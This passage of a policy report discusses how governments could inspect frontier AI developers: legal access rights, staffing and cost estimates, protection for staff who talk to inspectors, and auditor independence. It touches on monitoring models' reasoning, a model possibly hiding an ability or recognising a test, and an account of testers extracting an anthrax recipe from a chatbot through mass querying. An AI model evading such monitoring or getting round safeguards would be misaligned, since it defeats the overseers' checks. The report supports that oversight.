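Article 92 covers access to the model, and probably to versions with reduced safeguards, but it does not mention weights. A developer would probably argue that testing through an interface was enough. Neither article mentions interviewing staff or entering offices. The Commission's competition inspectors, by contrast, can enter a company's premises without warning, copy its records and ask staff to explain them. The AI Office would probably need a developer's consent to place evaluators inside the company for several months.

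The steps in Article 92 can also take time. The office must always consult the board before it asks for the model. Unless it is investigating a systemic risk, it must also first send questions, wait for the answers and find them insufficient. Waiting for answers may be acceptable for a model already on the market, but not for one due to launch in two weeks.

### What California and New York make developers disclose

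California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to make statements about safety, but not to admit inspectors. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500m must publish a safety framework. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their catastrophic risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

The same companies must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" (the law's wording, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues). All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

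New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's law closely. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) presents SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Under this approach, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies check their claims. So far the law does much more to make companies disclose claims than to have those claims checked. Neither state's law gives officials a general right to test an unreleased model or enter a developer's offices.

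The disclosures would still help an inspector who got such a right from another source. If a company states that it monitors all its internal agents, the inspector has a specific claim to test. SB 53 also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so a failed test could have legal consequences.

### The access nuclear inspectors have

US federal regulations (10 CFR 50.70) require nuclear power companies to let inspectors examine their premises, records, activities and nuclear material, so inspectors do not have to negotiate for access. If the regulator asks, the company must also provide rent-free office space for the inspectors' exclusive use.

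The company must give a resident inspector who has shown identification and complied with the security and radiation rules "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to that of regular plant employees. It must also ensure that its employees and contractors do not tell others at the plant that an inspector has arrived, unless the inspector asks them to. Without this rule, a guard at the gate could warn staff of a surprise visit. At an AI developer, ten minutes' warning could be enough for staff to tighten an agent's permissions or move a conversation to a private channel.

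Charnock and colleagues think surprise visits to AI developers would be hard to arrange. Evaluators first need vetting, company computers and supervision, and a visit might force a developer to pause a large training run. Most of this preparation can be done once, well before any visit. A state could vet named inspectors and have the developer issue their computers, much as the nuclear rules provide for site access in advance. Inspectors could then read logs and interview staff without interrupting a training run.

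The nuclear regulator can insist on these terms because nobody may operate a power reactor without a licence. Frontier developers need no such licence, but a legislature can require any company above a certain size to admit inspectors. Under SB 53, computing power and revenue already determine which companies must publish reports.

| Route | Can the developer refuse? | What officials get | Main gap |
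|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI's and UK AISI's agreements | Yes | Models before release, sometimes with safeguards reduced | Access can end at any time |
| Executive Order 14409 | Yes | Models above a classified cyber threshold, for up to 30 days | Earlier internal use, and other kinds of danger |
| EU AI Act, Article 91 | No | Documents and written answers | Officials depend on the developer's account |
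| EU AI Act, Article 92 | No | The model and, if needed, source code | Staff and premises |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No | Safety frameworks, risk summaries and incident reports | No inspection to test the claims |
| 10 CFR 50.70 | No | Premises, records and activities, without notice | Applies only to nuclear facilities |

A state that wants to inspect frontier developers would need the right of entry in the table's last row and Article 92's right to test a model, but no law in the table gives both.

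### Trade secrets, theft and lawsuits

Developers object that outsiders could take trade secrets, give thieves access to the model weights, or create evidence for lawsuits. These risks are real, but other industries have found ways to admit inspectors despite similar risks.

Deep access can be safer than shallow access if it takes place on site. A remote tester logs in over the internet, and anyone who steals the login gets the tester's access. Charnock and colleagues note that if the login reaches the model's internals, a thief might be able to copy the weights or remove safety controls. On site, inspectors can use the developer's computers in a locked room while the system logs everything they do.

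The European Central Bank's inspectors work in lockable rooms at the bank they are inspecting, with read-only access to its systems. In American patent cases, experts read the other side's source code on a secured computer in a lawyer's office and cannot take copies away.

Inspectors can remember what they learn, even if they only see it in a locked room. Vetting can exclude people with obvious ties to a rival or a foreign government, and a *cooling-off period* can bar inspectors from working for a competitor for a year or so after they leave. Charnock and colleagues argue that, with strong enough restrictions, an inspector could be less of a risk than an employee, who may be able to move straight to a competitor. In California, the legislature might have to impose the cooling-off period, because the state's courts refuse to enforce most contracts that stop people from joining a competitor.

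Some developers will want to withhold all information on certain subjects. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic told its staff to share information with METR except in certain categories, including "model architectures", which it considered especially likely to leak. An architecture is the design of a model's network, and it would be extremely valuable to a competitor. It may also matter for safety, because developers currently monitor models partly by reading their written reasoning, and a new architecture could let a model do more of this reasoning without writing it down.

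A blanket exclusion could therefore prevent inspectors from answering an important safety question. The state could instead allow two or three vetted inspectors to study the architecture in a locked room and report only how it affects monitoring. A developer has more reason to accept inspection by public officials, who can face criminal penalties for leaking, than by a nonprofit that also inspects its competitors.

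Developers also need some control over what inspectors take off site. But if developers can read or confiscate an inspector's notes, they can learn which employees talked and prepare for the next question. An independent third party could hold the notes and check them for secrets before the inspector leaves with them.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that a developer could redact information from the published report if it was security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. "Commercially sensitive" needs a narrow definition, since almost any bad finding could hurt sales. According to Hindustan Times, METR said OpenAI redacted some of the monitoring pilot's findings.

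Charnock and colleagues propose that the evaluator keep editorial control and say whether a redaction affects the report's conclusions. A government should go further and insist that its own officials receive the full text. Charnock's group also lists an exit clause, which lets the developer withdraw before the evaluator publishes, as one possible way to encourage participation. A government should refuse such a clause because it would make publication most likely when the findings are harmless.

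Developers also have reason to worry about lawsuits. In 2020 an American court ordered the bank Capital One to give a security consultant's report on a data breach to the people suing it. Under a voluntary scheme, a developer that lets inspectors in may create similar documents, which puts it at a disadvantage to competitors that refuse. A law covering every large developer would remove that disadvantage.

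American banking law partly addresses the remaining risk. A bank that gives its supervisor a legally privileged document, such as a lawyer's advice, keeps the right to withhold it from everyone else. An AI law could copy this rule. Victims could still obtain the developer's ordinary records through the courts, so the developer would not escape liability by showing its files to an inspector.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

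On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. The company and the researchers give conflicting reasons for the firings.

OpenAI said an internal investigation had found that three safety researchers it fired had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company denied firing them for raising safety concerns or speaking out, but did not say publicly what information was involved.

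The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had investigated the three because it suspected them of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal design of its models. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company considered Signal an unapproved channel but said its use was not the only reason for the dismissals, according to EconoTimes.

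The researchers call the stated reasons a pretext. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing its intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). All three had been pressing OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring. They feared it would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from outside oversight. OpenAI said it remained committed to bringing in outside assessors.

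The public evidence does not show who is right. Both leakers and people who are careful about security use disappearing messages, and OpenAI has not published its findings. OpenAI could have had clear policies on secrets while Korbak believed he was doing his job, if those policies did not specify what someone assigned to work with evaluators could tell them.

Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may discourage the remaining staff from talking, because the staff cannot see the evidence either. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Wang's worry that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". An inspector would then get cautious answers even from people with nothing to hide.

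SB 53 protects staff who work on safety risks when they report a serious danger or a violation to California's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not when they report it to a nonprofit such as METR. It also covers only reports of this kind, while most conversations with an inspector are about ordinary matters, such as how a monitor works.

American nuclear workers have broader protection. Inspectors may talk to them in private. Their employers may not punish them for giving the regulator information about a suspected violation, or make them sign agreements that discourage them from doing so.

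An AI statute could let staff speak freely to appointed evaluators, including about company secrets, and give staff a secure channel for doing so that the developer does not read. The developer could still discipline someone who passed the same secrets to a friend or a journalist. Before dismissing an employee who had recently spoken to evaluators, the developer would have to give written reasons to the oversight body, which could examine the evidence in confidence. A company with good grounds could then prove them without discussing the employee in public.

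### Clauses for an access agreement or statute

A government can use this list to draft a law or check an agreement that a developer offers. The time limits are suggestions.

- The terms cover every model above a stated level of computing power or capability, including models that the developer uses only internally.
- Access begins during training. The developer notifies the checker before internal deployment, after a serious incident, and when it gives its agents important new tools or permissions.
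- The terms list each kind of access separately, from a model with reduced safeguards to interviews with staff.
- The checker may ask for anything else that it needs. The developer agrees within two working days or gives a specific reason in writing, and a named official settles disputes.
- The developer confirms in writing which version of the model it has supplied, and reports later changes.
- The developer keeps training and agent logs for at least two years, and deletes nothing relevant after an incident.
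- The checker gets a minimum period for the work and enough computing power to finish it.
- Vetted inspectors may enter without notice, and staff may not warn colleagues that they have arrived.
- Sensitive work takes place on the developer's computers and premises. The developer may log what inspectors open, but may not read their notes.
- The developer may redact only listed kinds of secret, and only from the public version of a report. It cannot block publication.
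- Showing a privileged document to the checker does not waive the privilege.
- The developer may not sue inspectors for good-faith work within the agreed scope.
- Staff may speak to inspectors in private and through a secure channel, and the developer may not punish them for it.
- The checker may return to test whether a repair works.
- A developer that ends a voluntary agreement gives 90 days' notice and publishes its reasons. Inquiries already under way continue to the end.
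- If another government asks the developer to withhold access, the developer tells the checker at once.

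## Hiring, paying and equipping the technical staff

Inspectors who are allowed to read any of a developer's logs must also be able to spot problems in them. An oversight body usually has to compete with the companies it will inspect to hire people who can do this.

### The skills and what each is for

Some of the skills in the table are much easier to find outside AI companies than others.

| Skill | What it is for | Where a government can recruit |
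|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | Designing tests, getting a model's best performance, and judging how certain the result is | Private evaluators, universities, developers |
| Training and infrastructure engineering | Reading training logs, finding out which model version runs where, and spotting gaps in monitoring | Mostly developers and cloud computing companies |
| Interpretability | Studying a model's activations for signs that it has recognised a test or is hiding an ability | Developers and a few research groups |
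| Cybersecurity | Attacking the developer's monitoring and containment, and checking how it guards the weights | Intelligence agencies, security firms |
| Biology and chemistry | Judging whether a model's advice would really help someone make a weapon | National laboratories, universities, defence ministries |
| Incident investigation | Reconstructing what an agent did and who knew about it, and preserving the evidence | Accident investigators, security response teams |
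| Audit and law | Comparing practice with the safety framework, and keeping the body's demands lawful | Financial, competition and data protection regulators |

Many checks need two of these skills at once. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four UK AISI experts trying to get instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot. The chatbot refused at first, so they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of questions, and it eventually produced a recipe. Getting the recipe took skill with language models, and judging whether it would work requires knowledge of microbiology.

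An oversight body also needs people to organise its work. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) lists ten kinds of technology specialist, as well as operations staff who track exchanges with each company and flag missed deadlines and inconsistencies. Without these staff, a developer could give two teams different answers without anyone noticing. UK AISI hires programme managers who turn vague research questions into plans and recommend stopping work that isn't useful.

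### Staff, money and pay at the public bodies

CAISI gets $10m a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts CAISI's funding for fiscal 2026 at about $15m because it counts part of a loan from a government technology fund. The institute estimates that a technical post costs about $350,000 a year including overheads, so $10m would pay for 28 people if none of it were spent on computing.

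There is wide support for increasing CAISI's funding, but no agreement on how much. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) sets out a plan to raise it from $11m to $28m in fiscal 2027. A House bill would provide $20m a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100m, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. OpenAI has also asked for more money for the centre.

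The centre has had high turnover among its directors. One lost his job within days of starting in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. The head of the centre's parent institute, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has been acting director since. A new permanent director would have to replace any senior staff who move to the White House.

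UK AISI is much larger than CAISI. It told Transformer in August 2025 that it had about 250 staff, 90 of them technical (*Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*), and it now reports over 100 technical staff. The New York Times' count of "roughly 100 employees" in May 2026 therefore probably leaves out the policy and operations teams. The newspaper also reports £360m (about $480m) of government backing. The Associated Press puts UK AISI's budget at eight times CAISI's, which would be about $80m a year. If that is right, the £360m must cover several years. UK AISI had only an interim director in May 2026.

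The EU AI Office had about 145 staff in August 2026, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, but most do not supervise frontier developers. The safety unit, which does, had 36 people, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* puts the number at over 40, most with technical backgrounds. The safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit together employ 71 people and expect about 40 more posts in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The new posts depend on the budget, and some are for lawyers and paralegals.

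The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* reports that its new head, Matthieu Delescluse, has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience in telecoms policy, but no direct experience in AI safety. A head who knows how the Commission works may still be useful if his staff have the technical knowledge.

The UK AI Security Institute makes most offers at between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, according to its August 2026 job advertisement *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*. The top figure is about $195,000, roughly the same as the most senior step of the general US civil service scale in Washington. In 2025 the EU AI Office advertised salaries between $55,000 and $120,000, on which staff pay little tax.

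Technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn over $1m a year, Transformer reports, and a few have received packages worth hundreds of millions. A developer can therefore pay an engineer at least five times UK AISI's top salary. Recruits may also have to give up shares. Ian Hogarth, UK AISI's chair, sold his stake in Anthropic after he joined to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4bn in early 2023 and could soon be worth $900bn.

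METR competes for the same people, using mainly donors' money. In 2024 it obtained about $17m through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic fund. This was more than CAISSI's yearly allocation, though the grant is not yearly income. METR can set its own salaries, but it has to keep persuading donors to fund them.

### Ways to recruit against the pay gap

A government can pay technical staff on a separate scale. UK AISI does this by adding a technical allowance to an ordinary civil service salary. At the top level, the base salary is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395. The institute also pays 28.97% of the base salary into the employee's pension, but nothing on the allowance. American bank regulators have long set their own pay outside the general federal scale. The Institute for Progress notes that NIST also has special powers to pay senior researchers above the general limit.

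Higher pay probably helps most with people who want the job but have commitments, such as a mortgage, that they could not meet on the ordinary salary. It will not attract someone whose main aim is to earn as much as possible. It can cause resentment among officials who do similar work on the ordinary pay scale. If the extra pay is an allowance, a minister looking for savings may find it easier to cut than a salary.

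Fixed terms make the pay cut temporary. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wants CAISSI to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", and many UK AISI staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages to serve one. Someone who has just left a developer also knows how training works there now, which a career official might not. But the oversight body loses that knowledge when the person leaves, and it must start recruiting a replacement well before then. The EU AI Office offers new contract staff one-year contracts that can be extended to six years in total. An engineer may not want to move a family to Brussels for a job that could end after a year.

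Seconded staff work for the government while their home employer keeps their job open and sometimes continues to pay them. American agencies can borrow staff from universities and from each other, and NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invites guest researchers. Secondments are quick and cheap to arrange, but the home employer can recall its staff, and usually does so when it is busy itself. A government should not borrow staff from a developer to inspect that developer. The Institute for Progress calls secondments a stopgap that could not support even a minimal version of CAISSI.

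Contractors are useful for specialised work that lasts a few weeks, such as attacking one monitoring system. The institute's budget for CAISSI allows about 10% for contracts and grants. As with IVOs, a body that relies on contractors for its main work may lose the ability to judge that work. The best contractors may also be working for developers, or may be unavailable when an incident happens.

Several agencies or countries can also share a pool of experts. The EU AI Office can draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. In the United States, the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security have specialists who could help CAISI build tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. Sharing makes sense for skills that each body needs only occasionally. It works badly in an emergency, because everyone needs the same few experts at once and most of them have other jobs.

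Public bodies also compete with each other for staff. At least two people moved from the EU AI Office to UK AISI in 2025. National regulators have even less to offer. Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, said these regulators were losing technical staff to companies that could pay "exponentially more" (Bloomberg Law, *EU AI Act Enforcement Hampered By Lack of Funding, Expertise*, 2025).

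Some improvements to hiring cost little. Hiring at the EU AI Office takes several months, and candidates have accepted other jobs while waiting. A government could make offers within a few weeks and complete the slower checks before the start date. The EU AI Office is also limited to hiring EU citizens, whereas UK AISI accepts nearly all nationalities for many technical roles. For example, an American, Xander Davies, leads the UK AISI team that tests models' safeguards by attacking them.

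Besides money, UK AISI offers things that many researchers want, such as early access to several companies' models, plenty of computing power and opportunities to publish. CAISSI's decision to stop publishing probably makes recruitment harder, since researchers need a public record of their work to get their next job.

### How nuclear and bank regulators staff a site

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant, one of them senior, and more at some sites with several reactors. The residents are generalists who walk around the plant, attend its meetings and read its records of faults. Specialists in subjects such as radiation protection and security visit from regional offices.

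Two resident inspectors are enough at a nuclear plant partly because the plant changes slowly and has already passed a long licensing review, neither of which is true of a frontier developer. The division between residents and visiting specialists is still worth copying, because an AI inspector who attends meetings and reads incident reports every day can notice when the oversight body should send a biologist or an interpretability researcher.

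Bank regulators use larger teams. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 dedicated staff at each of the largest banks, and other agencies had teams there too. In 2012 about 40 examiners from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and 70 from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency were working at JPMorgan Chase, according to press reports at the time.

That year one of the bank's investment units lost about $6bn on derivatives, and neither regulator had stationed anyone in that unit's offices. Even with more than a hundred examiners, regulators can miss a large problem if nobody looks in the right place. Similarly, an AI inspectorate could station many people at a developer to test chatbots and still miss a small research team training an unusual model.

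### An estimate for five developers

Neither industry's numbers apply directly to AI, but a government can estimate its needs from a few inputs. The inputs below are all assumptions, chosen to show the method.

| Input | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Developers to inspect | 5 |
| Areas of expertise at each developer | 6 (every row of the skills table except audit and law) |
| Inspectors per area | 2, so that each can check the other's work |
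| Share of working time an inspector is available | 70%, after leave, illness, training and waiting for clearance |
| Staff in a central laboratory | 60 |
| Extra staff for management, audit and law | 20% |
| Yearly cost per person | $350,000 |

Keeping two inspectors on each of six areas at five developers requires 60 people on any given day. At 70% availability, that takes a staff of 86 (60 ÷ 0.7), or about 17 for each developer, which is within the Federal Reserve's range. The central laboratory, which builds tests and studies problems common to several companies, adds 60 people, bringing the total to 146. Another 20% makes about 175, and at $350,000 each they cost about $61m a year.

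The cost per person is an estimate from the Institute for Progress, which multiplied a salary of $195,200 by about 1.8 to cover other costs, based on NIST's own spending. The institute uses the same estimate for all staff, so it is probably too high for administrators and too low for the most senior engineers.

The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | People | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
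| None | 175 | $61m |
| 3 developers | 134 | $47m |
| 8 developers | 238 | $83m |
| 1 inspector per area | 124 | $43m |
| 3 inspectors per area | 227 | $79m |
| 60% availability | 192 | $67m |
| 80% availability | 162 | $57m |
| Laboratory of 30 | 139 | $49m |
| Laboratory of 120 | 247 | $86m |
| $250,000 per person | 175 | $44m |
| $500,000 per person | 175 | $88m |

The most debatable assumption is that every developer needs two full-time inspectors in each of the six areas. Biologists are busy when a new model is ready for testing but may have little to do between tests. If four specialists in biology and chemistry and four in interpretability covered all five developers, instead of ten of each, the total would fall to about 155 people and $54m.

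The estimate also suggests that a government could afford to pay much more for the scarcest skills. Spending $1m a year instead of $350,000 on each of the 20 people who are hardest to recruit would add $13m a year. Their salaries would still be below developers' best offers, but the gap would be much smaller. The larger obstacle is probably political, since these engineers would earn several times as much as the minister they report to.

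The Institute for Progress estimates that CAISI needs $84m a year to carry out all the tasks the administration has given it. Adding the institute's allowances for further overheads, contracts and computing raises the $61m estimate to about $80m. The similarity between the two totals is weaker evidence than it looks, because both estimates use the same cost per person, and the institute's estimate covers evaluation and standards rather than inspections inside companies.

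Time may limit a new body more than money does. *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024) reports that the EU AI Office had about 85 staff in December 2024. The office has since grown by roughly three people a month. At that rate, a new inspectorate would take almost five years to reach 175 staff. It would do better to start with one small team at each developer, including a security specialist and a training engineer, and add the other areas as it recruits.

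### Computing, secure rooms and clearances

The Institute for Progress budgets computing at 8% of staff and overhead costs, or about $5m here. Whether that is enough depends on how long the tests run. Suppose the laboratory gives each model version 500 tasks, with ten attempts at each, and pays $20 per attempt. Testing one version then costs $100,000, and testing every developer's models monthly costs $6m a year.

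Short tasks will reveal less, however, as frontier models can now work independently for days. If an attempt at a longer task cost $200, the same programme would cost $60m, as much as employing the whole staff. The body could test fewer versions or make fewer attempts, but its results would be less certain. Developers should therefore provide the computing for tests on their own models. The body still needs some of its own machines so that it can build tests without showing them to the companies.

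Testers can handle a developer's trade secrets in a locked room at its offices, but classified work needs a room that the security services have approved, with computers separate from ordinary networks. Such rooms are expensive and slow to build, so a new body should borrow space from a defence or energy laboratory at first. If the developer's model cannot run in that room, the testers may have to work from saved answers, without being able to ask the model follow-up questions.

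Security clearance requirements reduce the number of people a body can hire. UK AISI's August advertisement requires *security check* clearance, for which a candidate should normally have lived in Britain for the past five years. The institute sponsors the clearance application, so candidates do not need clearance before they apply for the job. But a foreign researcher who moved to London last year might meet the nationality requirement and still be unable to get clearance. A three-month wait for clearance would also use up a quarter of a one-year secondment if the person could not do useful work in the meantime.

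An oversight body should therefore require clearance only for posts that involve secret information, mainly in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Other new staff can start on unclassified tests. Clearances are also a problem for private evaluators. According to MeriTalk, Josh Gottheimer, a member of Congress who wants mandatory government reviews, argues that outside testers lack the capacity and clearances to replace those reviews. Governments could partly answer this objection by sponsoring clearances for selected evaluators, though the evaluators would still have too few people.

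### How far AI tools can replace staff

AI tools can already do much of the central laboratory's work, such as writing test code, trying thousands of ways around a safeguard and searching long logs. Someone has to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to find out whether it solved a problem properly, guessed repeatedly, or failed because the question was faulty. An AI tool can do the first reading and leave the doubtful cases to a person.

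The tool may miss problems, and the only way to measure how often is to check its work. Suppose it screens 100,000 agent logs and flags 1,000 as suspicious. An inspector reads those and a random sample of 200 from the other 99,000, and finds nothing wrong in the sample. The tool could still have missed problems in as many as about 1.5% of the unflagged logs, or nearly 1,500. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would require a clean sample of about 3,000.

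Inspectors also have to decide whose AI to use. The best tool may come from the developer under inspection, and it may share weaknesses with the model it is checking or fail to flag that model's mistakes. Using models from two companies reduces this risk, but both may have been trained on similar data and make some of the same mistakes. The body should also run its tools on machines that the developer cannot monitor, since the inspectors' questions would reveal what they suspect.

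People will still do some of the work for other reasons. An engineer worried about a manager's decision may talk to an inspector she has met several times, but probably not to a chatbot. A person also has to be responsible for a finding that could delay a product worth billions, and defend it in court if the developer sues.

If AI tools let the central laboratory halve its staff to 30, the estimate would fall by about 36 people and $13m. A government should be cautious about counting on that saving, because developers have the same tools and may produce more models, internal agents and code for the inspectors to check.

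## Keeping the checker independent

A skilled team with full access can still write a softer report than its evidence supports. So far, developers have mostly chosen which evaluators to let in. OpenAI said in October 2026 that it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). It was still unclear who should fund such evaluators or whom they should report to.

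### How checkers lose their independence

A developer that chooses its own evaluator can get a lenient report even if the evaluator is honest. Competent evaluators differ in how much evidence they want before they raise an alarm, so a developer that talks to three of them and hires the least worried will probably get a reassuring report.

Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans and paid an agency to rate how safe the bundles were. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the AI policy researcher Keller Scholl writes that if an analyst refused to give the top rating, the bank went to a more compliant agency.

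Paying the evaluator gives the developer more influence over it, because a client can cut the fee or the time, as the designer of the Miami footbridge did. The evaluator also has repeat business to lose. If it has three similar clients and loses one over a harsh report, it loses a third of its income at once, while any penalty for leniency may come years later or never. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake.

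An evaluator that takes no money from developers still depends on them for access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on the state's new auditor laws, said evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in" (Jefferson Public Radio, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026).

Evaluators may hope for a job at the company they are checking, which can pay several times their salary. They might therefore try not to seem difficult, even if nobody at the company mentions a job. This affects government inspectors as much as private ones. Evaluators who used to work for a developer may also have friends there or own shares in it.

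A developer that controls publication can influence a report before the evaluator writes it. The evaluator may leave out a paragraph it expects the developer to remove, or soften one finding in exchange for keeping another, and readers cannot tell what is missing.

Donations avoid some of these problems but create other ties. Fortune (2026) reported that AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes frontier AI auditing, lists Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company among its funders. The AI Underwriting Company, an insurance business, could gain customers if audits became common. AVERI has also accepted money from current and former employees of frontier developers, though not from executives.

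### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy for several of these pressures at once on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required factories with high pollution potential to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured pollution in the air and waste water, and sent a report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator.

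Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements, since factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile factory, the most common kind in the study. This was despite rules that looked strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

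The experiment covered the audits for 2009 and 2010 at 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers put 233 of them, chosen at random, under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool of money raised for the study. The fee was 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and usually leave a small profit.
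- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These were the *back-checks*.
- In the second year, the auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned more. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, perhaps because a very clean result would have looked suspicious. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely in this way, which lowers the rate to about 6%.

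Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and the improvement remained when the researchers compared each firm's work under the two. The new rules therefore changed how auditors behaved, and did not merely replace dishonest firms with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

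The researchers introduced all the parts together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. For example, if auditors received a higher fee but faced no back-checks, a factory could still pay one on the side for a clean report. The results do show that the old safeguards were inadequate. Rotation probably did little because the next auditor also wanted to win clients. After the experiment, the regulator began changing its rules to make audits independent, according to 3ie, an organisation that supports evaluations of development programmes.

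### What carries over to five AI developers

In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 audit firms worked for the factories. A country might have only three competent evaluators for five frontier developers, so it could not simply copy the Gujarat rules.

Random assignment would still stop an evaluator from winning clients by being lenient. But if one of the three evaluators lacks the skills for a job and another recently worked for the developer, only one remains, and the developer can predict the assignment. A state could widen the choice by including foreign evaluators and its own technical team.

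Paying evaluators from a central pool suits AI well as long as developers are required to contribute. If one of five developers left a voluntary pool, the evaluators could lose a fifth of their income. A flat fee makes less sense, because a company with thousands of internal agents takes longer to inspect than one with a few. The state could instead set a budget for inspecting each developer in advance and not let the developer negotiate it down.

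Back-checks would have to work differently for AI, because re-checking one developer in five would mean one repeat inspection a year, which is too few to tell a careless evaluator from an unlucky one. Repeating a random fifth of the work at every developer would be better, for example by rerunning tests on the same version of the model and rereading agent logs. The engineering colleges that did the back-checks in Gujarat never competed with the auditors for the factories' business, so they had little reason to be harsh or lenient. A government team could play this role for AI more easily than a rival evaluator could.

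Bonuses for accuracy would be hard to copy in AI testing. Two teams that test the same model may disagree because one found a better way to bring out its abilities, and a bonus for agreement would penalise that team. Measurements of emissions from the same chimney should be similar whichever team takes them, so a large gap suggests an error.

The fall in pollution also depended on a regulator that punished offenders. Honest reports about AI developers would have less effect if the government rarely acted on them.

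### Insurers instead of hired verifiers

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), Gabriel Weil, a law professor and fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, argues against the IVO model, in which developers usually choose and pay a licensed private verifier. He thinks competition between IVOs would reward the most lenient. He also thinks that if certification protected developers from lawsuits, they would do only what the certificate required instead of reducing risk in the most effective way.

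Supporters of IVOs rely on the government to revoke the licences of lenient ones. Weil replies that the government would need experts to tell when an IVO was too lenient, and that if it had them, it would have much less reason to outsource the work. Scholl doubts that penalties would be large enough. The accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of just $745,000.

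Weil would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. Insurers would have a reason to judge a developer's risk accurately, because they pay the claims if they underestimate it and lose the client if they overestimate it. The insurer would monitor the developer throughout the policy and could refuse further cover until the developer fixed a problem. A major change, such as a new frontier training run, would trigger a new assessment. Officials would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay, which they could do without judging a model.

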